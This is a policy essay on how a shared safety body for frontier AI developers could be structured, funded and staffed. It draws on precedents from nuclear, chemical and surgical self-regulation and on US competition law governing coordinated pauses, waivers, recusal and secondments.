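ARI would give the government the main role. Officials would set minimum standards, and new standards could never allow more danger than the old ones. Government examiners would check every large developer. Private evaluators could help later, if enough good ones existed. Their fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controlled, and no evaluator could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Only the government could impose penalties.

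Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency every advantage of an SRO, including high pay and faster procedures. But he argues that Congress doesn't do this for agencies and has repeatedly done it for SROs, in finance, energy and elsewhere. ARI suggests borrowing the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, which would close part of the gap.

Thomas's political argument is harder to answer. A president who controls the regulator can make it lenient towards friendly companies and harsh towards others. Kahn reports that the director of CAISI, the government's testing centre, resigned after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because he had once worked for Anthropic. ARI would restrain officials with legal criteria and court review, but these work better against an unjustified order than against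 a regulator that chooses not to act.

CAISI's troubles also count against Thomas's plan, because he would build the supervisor around CAISI. He and ARI agree that no rule should bind developers without government approval. They differ mainly over who writes the first draft of the rules. This matters less if the supervisor has enough experts to recognise a weak draft and replace it. If it doesn't, developers can get weak rules approved, and Thomas's main safeguard fails because of the same lack of government expertise that made an industry body attractive. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, planned without a supervisor, would lack even this safeguard.

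## Getting competitors to comply within competition law

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would have no law or government agency behind it, so its members would follow an unwelcome decision only if refusing cost them more than complying. Suppose delaying a model's release by three weeks would cost a developer $60 million. If the developer expects to lose $40 million of business when the body publicises its refusal, it will release the model anyway. If its insurer would also charge it $30 million more, refusing would cost $70 million and the developer will wait.

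Industry groups in nuclear power, chemicals and medicine have tried to create this kind of pressure, with very different results. AI developers face the further difficulty that competition law restricts what they may promise one another, because they compete for the same customers.

### Nuclear power: peer pressure with a regulator behind it

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. They feared that another serious accident at any company's plant could end nuclear power in the United States. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

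INPO's main tool is the peer evaluation. Roughly every two years, a team of about 20 people, some of them experienced staff from other companies, spends two weeks at a plant. The team watches the operators work, compares this with best practice elsewhere, and reports to the company's chief executive. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

The public never sees the ratings, but INPO's president shows them to the chief executives at a closed session of their annual conference. An executive whose plant has done badly must sit among dozens of colleagues whose businesses that plant puts at risk. A poor rating can also cost a company money, because the insurer that the companies jointly own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, considers the ratings when setting premiums. The insurer also requires INPO membership. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can close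 a plant, reinforces both pressures.

INPO could not fix the problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania on its own. Its evaluators had criticised the plant for years, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, had done too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty in the control room. The following January INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent Philadelphia Electric's board a scathing assessment that blamed senior management and found the company's recovery plan inadequate. Philadelphia Electric's chief executive and its president both left within months, and the plant restarted in 1989.

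INPO helped remove the head of a large company, though it had no legal power to do so. It succeeded only after the government had closed the plant and the owner was losing money every day. Years of criticism from respected peers had not been enough while the reactors were running.

Rees considers INPO a success, and the industry's record did improve. The average reactor shut down automatically in response to a fault about seven times in 1980, and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also rewrote its own rules after Three Mile Island and the operators gained experience. Every company joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel,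 leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's evaluators nor the NRC's inspectors had caught it.

AI lacks most of the conditions that helped INPO:

- No American agency has a standing power to shut down a frontier developer's work on safety grounds. The export controls of June 2026 showed that the government can intervene, but nobody could predict when it would.
- Frontier developers have no jointly owned insurer that charges more for poor safety.
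- In the 1980s most electricity companies sold power in separate territories at prices that state regulators set. They could teach a neighbour to run its reactor better without losing a customer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't share so freely.
- Nuclear engineers broadly agreed on what a well-run plant looked like, partly because many had served in the US Navy's nuclear programme. AI developers still disagree about which tests matter.

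AI developers also fear that an accident at one company would hurt them all, but less than nuclear operators do, because some customers may give up on AI while others move to a competitor. Peer pressure may also work differently in a small group. A nuclear executive faced dozens of peers who had nothing to gain from his embarrassment, whereas the head of OpenAI would face only two or three rivals. They might welcome his embarrassment, or they might go easy on him so that he does the same for them next year.

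The founding developers could supply the missing insurance themselves by setting up a mutual insurer and letting the shared body's findings affect its premiums. The insurer would have to cover damage to other people as well as the developers' own losses, since otherwise the premiums would not reflect the largest dangers.

### Chemicals: a programme without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies elsewhere expected angry neighbours and strict new laws. Canadian producers responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care, and the American trade association adopted it in 1988. Its members had to accept a set of principles and six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. Each company assessed its own progress and reported it to the association, which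 sent no outside inspectors and in practice didn't expel members that fell behind.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using the emissions that several thousand American plants had to report to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Emissions fell among both members and non-members, but members improved more slowly.

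The association could truthfully report that its members had become cleaner since the programme began. Only the comparison with outsiders showed that the programme had probably not caused the improvement. A shared AI safety body could also take credit wrongly if it reported that its members' models had become safer each year without checking whether other developers' models had too.

King and Lenox suspected that companies used the programme to improve their reputations without having to change what they did at their plants, and that the dirtiest companies had the most to gain. Lenox and Jennifer Nash later compared four trade associations' environmental programmes and found that a credible threat of expulsion made a programme less attractive to heavy polluters.

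Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) revisited the question with a method meant to correct for which kinds of companies joined. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But their companion study estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. Both figures depend on statistical assumptions about why companies joined. The contrast makes sense, because an explosion can destroy the company's plant and kill its workers, while steady pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Companies may follow a voluntary code much more faithfully when it protects them too.

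From 2005 the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, required its members to be certified by independent auditors. It is hard to tell how much this helped. The association introduced a new management system and a security code in the same few years, and companies that disliked the expense could leave, which would make the remaining members look better. The certificate also shows that a company has a management system for controlling emissions, not that its emissions have fallen. The evidence that certification repaired the programme is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the original version failed to cut pollution.

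The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would accredit auditors from the start, an improvement on Responsible Care in its early years. It would still need to decide what happens to a developer that fails an audit. It would also learn more if auditors measured results, such as how often a model gets round its safeguards, as well as checking paperwork.

### Heart surgery: shared results and visits

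Surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont began pooling their records of coronary bypass operations in 1987, as the Northern New England Cardiovascular Disease Study Group. In their first comparison, the in-hospital death rate ranged from 3.1% to 6.3% across hospitals and from 1.9% to 9.2% across surgeons. Differences in how ill the patients were did not explain the variation.

The five hospitals agreed on a response, which they carried out in 1990 and 1991. All 23 surgeons received regular figures on their own results and those of the region. Staff took courses in improving routine processes, and teams from each hospital visited the others to watch whole operations, including the work of the nurses and the people who ran the heart-lung machines. Each hospital then decided for itself what to change, based on what its team had found useful.

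Gerald O'Connor and colleagues reported in 1996 that 74 fewer patients died in the next 6,488 operations than expected from the earlier results, a fall of 24%. This implies about 234 deaths instead of 308, or a death rate of about 3.6% instead of 4.8%.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and bypass surgery was improving in many places at the time. In 1997, William Ghali and colleagues found that deaths after bypass surgery in Massachusetts, which had no comparable statewide programme, fell by a similar amount in the early 1990s. The visits may still have saved lives, but O'Connor's comparison can't show how many, or separate the effect of the visits from that of the courses or the figures.

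The project is better evidence that professionals will show one another their failures under the right conditions. The group kept individual results confidential, the surgeons owned the data, and all of them wanted fewer patients to die. The hospitals were also far enough apart that most patients would not switch between them.

AI developers are trying something similar on a smaller scale. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a legally binding agreement to test each other's commercial models for weaknesses. Each would promise not to keep the other's data. The agreement would be firmer than the surgeons' arrangement because a company that broke it could be liable for damages. But it would cover models already on sale, so neither company would see the other's upcoming models.

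### Companies that refuse and companies that fear exclusion

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argues against coordination on the grounds that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, Fladgate reports. The chemical industry's accident record gives his argument some support. A developer will try to keep its agents from wrecking its own servers, even without help from competitors. But the chemical industry's pollution record counts against his argument, because a company has less reason to prevent harm that falls on other people.

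Meta does accept some common commitments. It signed the White House accord of 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the signatories promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the reports. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord has no penalties, and no agency supervises it.

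A public promise can still have legal force of another kind, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both consumer protection and competition law, can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that this could let the FTC punish developers that break the accord. A shared safety body could build on this by asking each company, including those that refuse to join, to publish what it will do and by when. These promises should be specific enough for an outsider to check, such as "We will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release", because a vague one like "We have robust controls" is very hard to break. The FTC would also have to be willing to bring the case.

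Whether a refusal matters depends on what the members are trying to do together. Developers can still use a shared test and compare their results if Meta stays out, but if they jointly slow down without Meta, it can take the customers they lose. Members could agree to slow down only if every developer above a certain capability level does the same, but a single refusal would then cancel the plan.

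Outside pressure might persuade a company to comply after it has refused. Thomas suggests that the federal government could buy only from developers that meet standards approved by the government's testing centre, CAISI. Insurers and large customers could set similar conditions. Each insurer or customer should decide this independently, because competitors that jointly persuade suppliers to shun a rival risk being accused of an illegal boycott. Google has to be especially careful because it develops frontier models and also rents computing power to other developers.

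Aidan Gomez of Cohere fears that the big laboratories will shut out smaller companies. He wrote that the rules for AI can't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. BetaKit reports that Cohere did sign November's Paris call, so it will accept common standards in at least some settings. 李 reports a related fear that the new authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models, who might have no part in writing its standards.

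The fear has a precedent in safety rules for electrical wiring. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association was due to vote on whether its code should allow plastic tubes for wiring alongside steel ones. Steel producers recruited new members and sent them to the meeting to vote against plastic, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A manufacturer of the plastic tubes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that the largest steel producer could be liable under competition law, even though the association was private and the subject was safety.

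Fees can exclude newcomers too. A $5 million assessment costs 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion, but 5% for one that earns $100 million. A shared body could charge in proportion to revenue, publish its test requirements, and let rejected applicants appeal to people who don't work for a competitor. These steps would answer much of Gomez's objection and make the body easier to defend in court.

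### Which agreements the law treats as dangerous

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", regardless of the companies' reasons.

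A safety agreement becomes riskier the more it limits what each company may build or sell.

| What competitors agree to do | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Share technical warnings | One developer tells the others how attackers got round a safeguard | Low |
| Run the same test | Everyone tests for help with biological weapons, and each developer decides alone what to do about the result | Fairly low, if nobody exchanges prices or launch plans |
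| Set a common standard | A model that fails gets no certificate | Moderate, and higher if the standard shuts out a competitor |
| Let a common auditor trigger pauses | One developer's failed test obliges the others to stop work on similar models | High |
| Slow down together | Everyone limits the computing power used for training | Highest, because a court may call it an agreement to limit output |

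A shared test gives each developer information and leaves it free to compete, whereas a joint slowdown delays better models for customers. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide for companies considering such a slowdown, observes that the wording and form of the agreement matter a great deal. A court would view a promise to invest jointly in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down collectively. If the court decides that an agreement's sole purpose is to restrict output, even a very good safety reason is unlikely to save it.

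The US Supreme Court has ruled against agreements between competitors even when they might serve a good cause. In 1978 it ruled against an engineering society that forbade its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had decided in favour of competition. In 1990 it ruled against a group of Washington lawyers who had jointly refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their very low fees. Better pay might well have improved the clients' defence, but the Court held the boycott illegal per se.

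Judges and officials also have reason to doubt companies that defend an agreement on safety grounds. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that would reduce smog. The companies settled without admitting the charge. An agreement about the pace of development can slow safety improvements as well as dangerous work.

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) applies these rules to a detailed plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous abilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models. They all investigate the danger and resume work once the models meet agreed safety conditions.

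The plan's legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit to pausing. If each one decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement for a court to condemn. If they sign a formal agreement to pause, a court may treat it as illegal per se. An intermediate option is for each developer to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but Felstead thinks it could still work like an agreement among the developers.

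The middle version is the closest to a shared safety body with the power to delay. Suppose the body finds that Anthropic's new model can take over a hospital's computer network. Its contract requires Anthropic to stop, and its separate contracts with OpenAI and Google require them to stop work on comparable models. Neither OpenAI nor Google has failed a test, yet customers now wait for three products instead of one. The body would run less legal risk if it warned OpenAI and Google about the danger, offered to test their models at once and delayed only those that failed.

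Felstead also points out that a pause is more likely to hold if developers commit to it in advance, notify one another, verify compliance and punish anyone who cheats, but that each of these features would help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made an agreement.

A developer can avoid the competition law problem by slowing down alone, because a decision it really makes alone is not an agreement with anyone. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if its security work wasn't ready. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that smaller research projects would continue and make up for some of the delay. But the pause leaves OpenAI and Google free to use those six weeks to move ahead.

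### The dispute over a waiver

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. He wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Indian Express quotes him as arguing that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

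OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, disagreed that the three companies needed a waiver before they could discuss safety. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety* describes an earlier blog post in which he promised a voluntary effort "with or without government support" and said this effort should complement binding federal rules. OpenAI and Anthropic may disagree less than it seems, because Lehane was defending talks about standards and safety, which are usually lawful, while Amodei also wanted coordination on pace, where the legal risk is much greater.

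The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said on 15 September that, in his personal opinion, alarm bells go off when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thought they were asking for barriers to protect them from new competitors, and he compared the request to digging a moat, as Mondaq reports. Some members of Congress also had doubts, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

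Officials were less worried about ordinary safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could allow it and offered to meet any developer with a concern. None had asked for a meeting by 17 September, according to *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, an account of his remarks in the Argentine publication Perfil. Jonathan Kanter, who held the same post under President Biden, said that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

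On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they seek an injunction and triple damages. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the plan was legally risky, and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one as evidence of intent.

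The plaintiffs have proved none of this. American courts require facts that point to an actual agreement, and executives who praise the same idea in public may still each decide alone. But the case shows why company lawyers are nervous. If a chief executive asks in public whether a safety plan is legal, the question may be quoted in a lawsuit within a week. Felstead notes that even a company that would eventually win might not want to spend years in court, especially since state attorneys general can also sue.

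By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. A narrow exemption might protect a meeting about a dangerous test result, while a broad one could also protect an agreement about when to launch products.

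Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) rejected a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that weighing safety against competition was beyond the agencies' expertise and could lead them to excuse other restraints for political reasons. The Chamber is a business lobby and doesn't name the contributors, so readers can't judge whether the group was balanced.

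### Legal routes for a shared body

Guidance is probably the quickest route. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department announced that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, such as the signature of a malicious program, without breaking competition law. Woodward said the administration was considering an update to cover AI. According to Mondaq, the 2014 statement is a good model for sharing vulnerabilities and incident reports but doesn't necessarily settle questions about the pace of development or release dates.

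A shared body could also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The body would describe exactly what it plans to do, and the department would say whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could submit its testing rules, its membership conditions and a list of subjects that members may not discuss. A favourable letter would reassure the founders, but it wouldn't stop consumers or states from suing.

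Congress has given research ventures and standards bodies some protection from antitrust liability. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge a qualifying joint venture by the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the government in time, a plaintiff who wins can normally recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. In 2004, Congress extended similar protection to organisations that develop standards through an open and balanced process, but not to the companies that take part in them.

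These laws suit a jointly owned testing laboratory or a body that writes technical standards, but not an agreed slowdown, because the protection for research ventures generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research. Holland & Knight therefore calls the existing protection partial and advises companies to involve the government.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the president sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow the agreement a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less restrictive agreement wouldn't achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

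Thomas proposes using the same power to create an early version of his self-regulatory organisation. It would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval. The White House could set this up without waiting for Congress, but the agreement would bind only companies that chose to join. A slowdown would also need a president who wants one. The Greek site Infocom reports that Trump has rejected a slowdown because he thinks it would help China.

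An American waiver would not protect developers from foreign competition authorities either. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the agreement. Developers that sell in Europe would therefore need advice on European competition law before agreeing in Washington on how fast to develop AI.

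New legislation would solve the problem most completely. Felstead points out that if a law required developers to stop at a certain level of capability, they would be obeying it rather than conspiring. Thomas's version would make membership of the shared body compulsory and add an exception to competition law for safety coordination.

Congress is considering narrower measures. OpenAI reportedly supports the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators, and leading senators are drafting a bill that would let the commerce secretary order safety tests before release, according to Infocom. Both deal with testing individual models, so neither would clearly allow competitors to agree on a common pace.

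Australia has gone further by announcing binding duties. On 10 November its government said it would require every frontier developer operating there to control serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce the rules with significant penalties. Meta could not opt out of such a law by declining to join an industry body, and Cohere could comply without its competitors' permission. The government has not yet published a draft, a starting date or the threshold for deciding which companies the law would cover.

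## Staffing the body

A law like the one Australia is planning can require developers to admit independent examiners, but most candidates for that job already work for developers. A shared safety body can hire them permanently, borrow them on secondment, or pay an outside firm that employs some of them. The choice affects which secrets developers will let the examiners see, and therefore how many of them the body can send to any one company.

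### Employees, secondees and contractors

| | Permanent employees | Secondees | Contracted outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Broad, and wider with each developer they examine | Deep, but mostly in one developer's methods | Deep in a speciality, such as cyberattacks or biology |
| Loyalty | To the body, unless they hope to join a developer next | Divided, because the employer decides their next promotion | To whoever renews the contract |
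| Cost | The highest fixed cost | Low for the body if the employer keeps paying the salary | High per week, but nothing between assignments |
| How fast knowledge goes stale | Probably within a year or two, unless they keep testing new models | Fresh on arrival, older by the end of a long loan | Slowly, if they work with several developers |
| What they may see | Whatever the developers have agreed to show the body | Possibly nothing confidential from a competitor | Whatever the contract lists |

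Permanent employees are the easiest to trust. Thomas expects full-time staff who report to the body's board to become loyal to the body rather than to any one developer. But their knowledge of how developers work goes out of date. An engineer who leaves Google for the body knows how Google trained its models that year, and two years later Google may train them quite differently. She can partly keep up by testing each new model, though she learns less from that than from building one.

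Secondees bring current knowledge and return to their employers before it becomes very outdated. But because they will return, they know whose goodwill they will need for their next job, like the factory specialists in Dalton's study.

Contractors are best for skills the body needs only occasionally. It can hire a team of biologists for six weeks and pay them nothing for the rest of the year. If a contractor charges twice what an employee costs per week, employing someone is cheaper only when the body needs that skill for more than half the year.

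Contractors' independence depends on who hires them. A developer that hires its own evaluators can limit their access or stop using them (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). If the shared body chose and paid the evaluators, a developer that disliked a finding couldn't simply switch to a more lenient one.

Contracts can also be very restrictive. On 16 November OpenAI announced that people from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" at the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access is very narrow. According to Von Arx, only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no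 standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A shared body's own staff might see much more, which creates a risk of espionage. According to the Council on Foreign Relations paper, a body with early access to every frontier laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. A foreign agency could recruit one examiner instead of one person at each company. The body could limit the damage by letting each examiner into only one or two developers' systems at a time. Some tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons would also require security clearances, which foreign nationals can't obtain, according to Thomas. Because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, this requirement would exclude some of the best candidates from the most sensitive work.

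### INPO's staff on loan

INPO, the nuclear industry's evaluation body, has combined permanent and borrowed staff for decades. It has 300 permanent staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*). The mix has barely changed since INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), which gives a permanent staff of about 300 and a total of about 360. At that time, borrowed people made up about a third of the technical staff and typically stayed for 18 to 24 months. In 2006 the industry also lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, many of them on the teams that visit plants.

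INPO also lends out its own employees. Jeff Place, an executive vice president who has spent 26 years at INPO, worked for a time on loan as a vice president at the electricity company Xcel Energy. These loans let employees refresh their knowledge without leaving INPO for good. An AI body would find this harder to do, because an examiner who had just spent a year inside Anthropic could not credibly examine Anthropic on her return, and OpenAI might not want her to examine it either.

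A loan can also help a career. Ho Nieh, a vice president at the power company Southern Nuclear, went to INPO as a loaned executive in June 2024. Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* reports that President Trump nominated him in July 2025 to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates Southern Nuclear. Ambitious people are more likely to accept a secondment if it can lead to a post like that, but such a career could also make outsiders wonder whose interests the person has in mind at each stage.

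INPO's members can lend staff fairly freely because they compete only in some areas. They must use what they learn through INPO to improve their plants, not to gain a commercial advantage, and INPO keeps certain cost and power-marketing data out of the exchange. Companies that design new reactors are more like AI developers, because each hopes to sell its own design. Place told Gallier that INPO is preparing non-disclosure agreements with some of them because they can't talk without one. INPO's long record of borrowing staff is therefore good evidence that the practice works among companies with few secrets from one another, but weak evidence that it would work for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

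### How a competitor misused a safety committee

The best-known warning about borrowed experts is *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1982. The society (ASME) writes a boiler safety code that most American states had adopted as law. The code required a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a boiler that runs dry can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel, a much smaller company, sold one with a built-in time delay, and early in 1971 it won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller.

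John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met with the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, who worked for a boiler insurance company. They planned a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay would satisfy the code, and another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's office passed the question to Hardin, who was allowed to answer without consulting the full subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply, which went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that a delay could be dangerous. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's device violated the code.

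Hydrolevel found out months later from a former customer and asked ASME for a correction. By then James had become the subcommittee's chairman. He stepped aside for the vote but reportedly still helped word the reply. In it, ASME conceded that the code did not forbid time delays, but the letter was too late and too grudging to undo the damage. Hydrolevel eventually went out of business.

The Court held ASME liable under competition law by six votes to three. ASME had not approved the scheme or gained anything from it, but James and Hardin had acted with what the law calls apparent authority, because customers had good reason to believe that the letter gave ASME's view. The majority thought that only ASME could take systematic steps against such abuse, and that liability would give it a reason to do so. A jury had put Hydrolevel's losses at $3.3 million, which competition law allows to be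 tripled, but an appeals court ordered a new trial on the amount.

A shared AI safety body would be exposed in the same way. Suppose a secondee from Google replies to a routine question with a letter saying that a new kind of safeguard doesn't meet the body's standard. Only OpenAI uses that safeguard, and Google's sales team shows the letter to hospitals choosing between the two companies. OpenAI could sue the body even if the body's chief executive had never heard of the letter.

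### Recusal, cooling-off periods and shares

The usual recusal rule, which stops people from judging their own employer, would not have stopped James, because the product he helped to condemn belonged to a competitor. A shared AI safety body therefore needs a recusal rule that covers competitors as well as employers. Given what James reportedly did after stepping aside, the rule must also apply to drafting and informal advice, not just votes.

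Two procedural rules would have helped Hydrolevel at least as much. No one should be able to answer alone on the body's behalf, and any company whose product would be affected by an answer should see the question before the answer goes out. INPO applies a version of the first rule to its decisions on training programmes. A panel of five, drawn from an accrediting board of 16 to 24 people, makes each round of decisions, and at least three of the five must come from outside the nuclear utilities.

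A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for a developer and making decisions about it, or between examining a developer and joining one of its competitors. It applies to people who move from one role to the other, so it would not have covered James, who held both at once. The UK had an embarrassing case in September 2026, when Matt Clifford joined Anthropic while he chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds research. *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026) reports that safeguards against a conflict of interest had been in place for five days when he resigned as chair, and that members of Parliament wanted to know how the arrangement had been cleared.

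The right length for a cooling-off period depends on how long confidential knowledge stays valuable. Competitors would pay for what an examiner knows about a developer's unreleased model, but that knowledge is worth much less once the model has been on sale for six months. Knowledge of a new training method could stay valuable for longer. Cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, because few researchers want to spend a year away from a field that changes so quickly.

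The period is also hard to enforce. California, where many AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from leaving to work for a competitor. If the developers instead promised one another not to hire the body's staff, they would risk another competition case. In 2010, the Justice Department accused Google, Apple and four other companies of making similar agreements. A safer method is to keep paying departing examiners for six months while they do no work. If each examiner earns $1 million a year, eight departures would cost $4 million.

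Shares need a stricter rule, because AI developers pay their researchers partly in stock. Suppose an examiner still owns $5 million of shares in a developer, and delaying its next model would reduce their value by 2%. Recommending the delay would cost her $100,000. Permanent staff should have to sell any shares in member companies before they start. A blind trust would not help much, since she would know what it contained. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell quickly, so the body may have to wait for some recruits to find a buyer. Secondees generally keep their shares as well as their jobs, so the body can protect itself only by limiting what they work on.

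### How many examiners recusal leaves

Suppose a shared safety body has 60 technical staff who each cost $1 million a year, or $60 million in all. Forty are permanent and 20 are secondees, four from each of five developers. A third of the technical staff are then on loan, roughly the share that INPO reported in 2007.

When the body examines OpenAI, the number of people it can use depends on the recusal rule:

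- If secondees must stay away only from their own employer, the four from OpenAI step aside and 56 people remain.
- If secondees may not see any competitor's secrets either, all 20 step aside and 40 remain.

The stricter rule leaves the body with 16 fewer examiners than the looser one, a reduction of 29%. Replacing them with permanent employees would cost another $16 million a year. If the secondees' employers pay their salaries, the body spends only $40 million under either rule, but the secondees do no confidential examinations for it.

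The looser rule is cheaper but does not solve the problem in Hydrolevel, because a Google secondee could still examine OpenAI. She might judge it too harshly, or judge it fairly but still remember what she saw when she returned to Google. Hiding the developer's name would not help much, since an experienced engineer could probably recognise a competitor's model after an hour of testing. Each developer could instead decide which outsiders to accept for which tests. OpenAI might let a Google secondee test whether a finished model helps with cyberattacks, but not look at how OpenAI trained it. The body would then need between 40 and 56 examiners, but developers might refuse the people most likely to find problems.

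The stricter rule seems the better default for a body shared by direct competitors. The 20 secondees could still design tests, teach permanent staff about new training methods, and explain which proposed rules would be impossible to follow.

### Thomas's plan for pay and safety officers

Thomas's plan for a self-regulatory organisation divides the work similarly. Permanent staff would carry the main responsibility, and member companies would lend people to the technical committees that draft the rules. Letting a competitor's employees draft rules is safer than letting them examine companies, because several companies read a general rule before it takes effect and the supervisor has to approve it. A secondee can still argue for a rule that suits her employer, though. ASME's trouble began when the people who wrote the code also interpreted it for a particular product, so secondees who help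 to write a rule should leave its interpretation to permanent staff.

Thomas suggests about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring good AI engineers, far more than older safety bodies spend per person. INPO's 2007 budget of $81.6 million came to about $227,000 for each of its 360 people, and that covered all expenses, not just pay. Even after inflation, this is well under half of Thomas's figure for pay alone. Some researchers would accept less for work they believe in, but a body that relied on this would lose people whenever a developer made them a generous offer.

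Besides salaries, the body would need to pay for a great deal of computing power to test frontier models. Hassabis wants industry to fund his proposed standards body so that it can afford both talent and computing, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. Thomas would raise the money through his levy on computing providers and let the organisation set its own budget, subject to the supervisor's approval. The sums are small for this industry. If five developers shared the $60 million payroll equally, each would pay $12 million, or 0.024% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion a year. A badly underfunded body would therefore suggest that the developers did not want it to find much.

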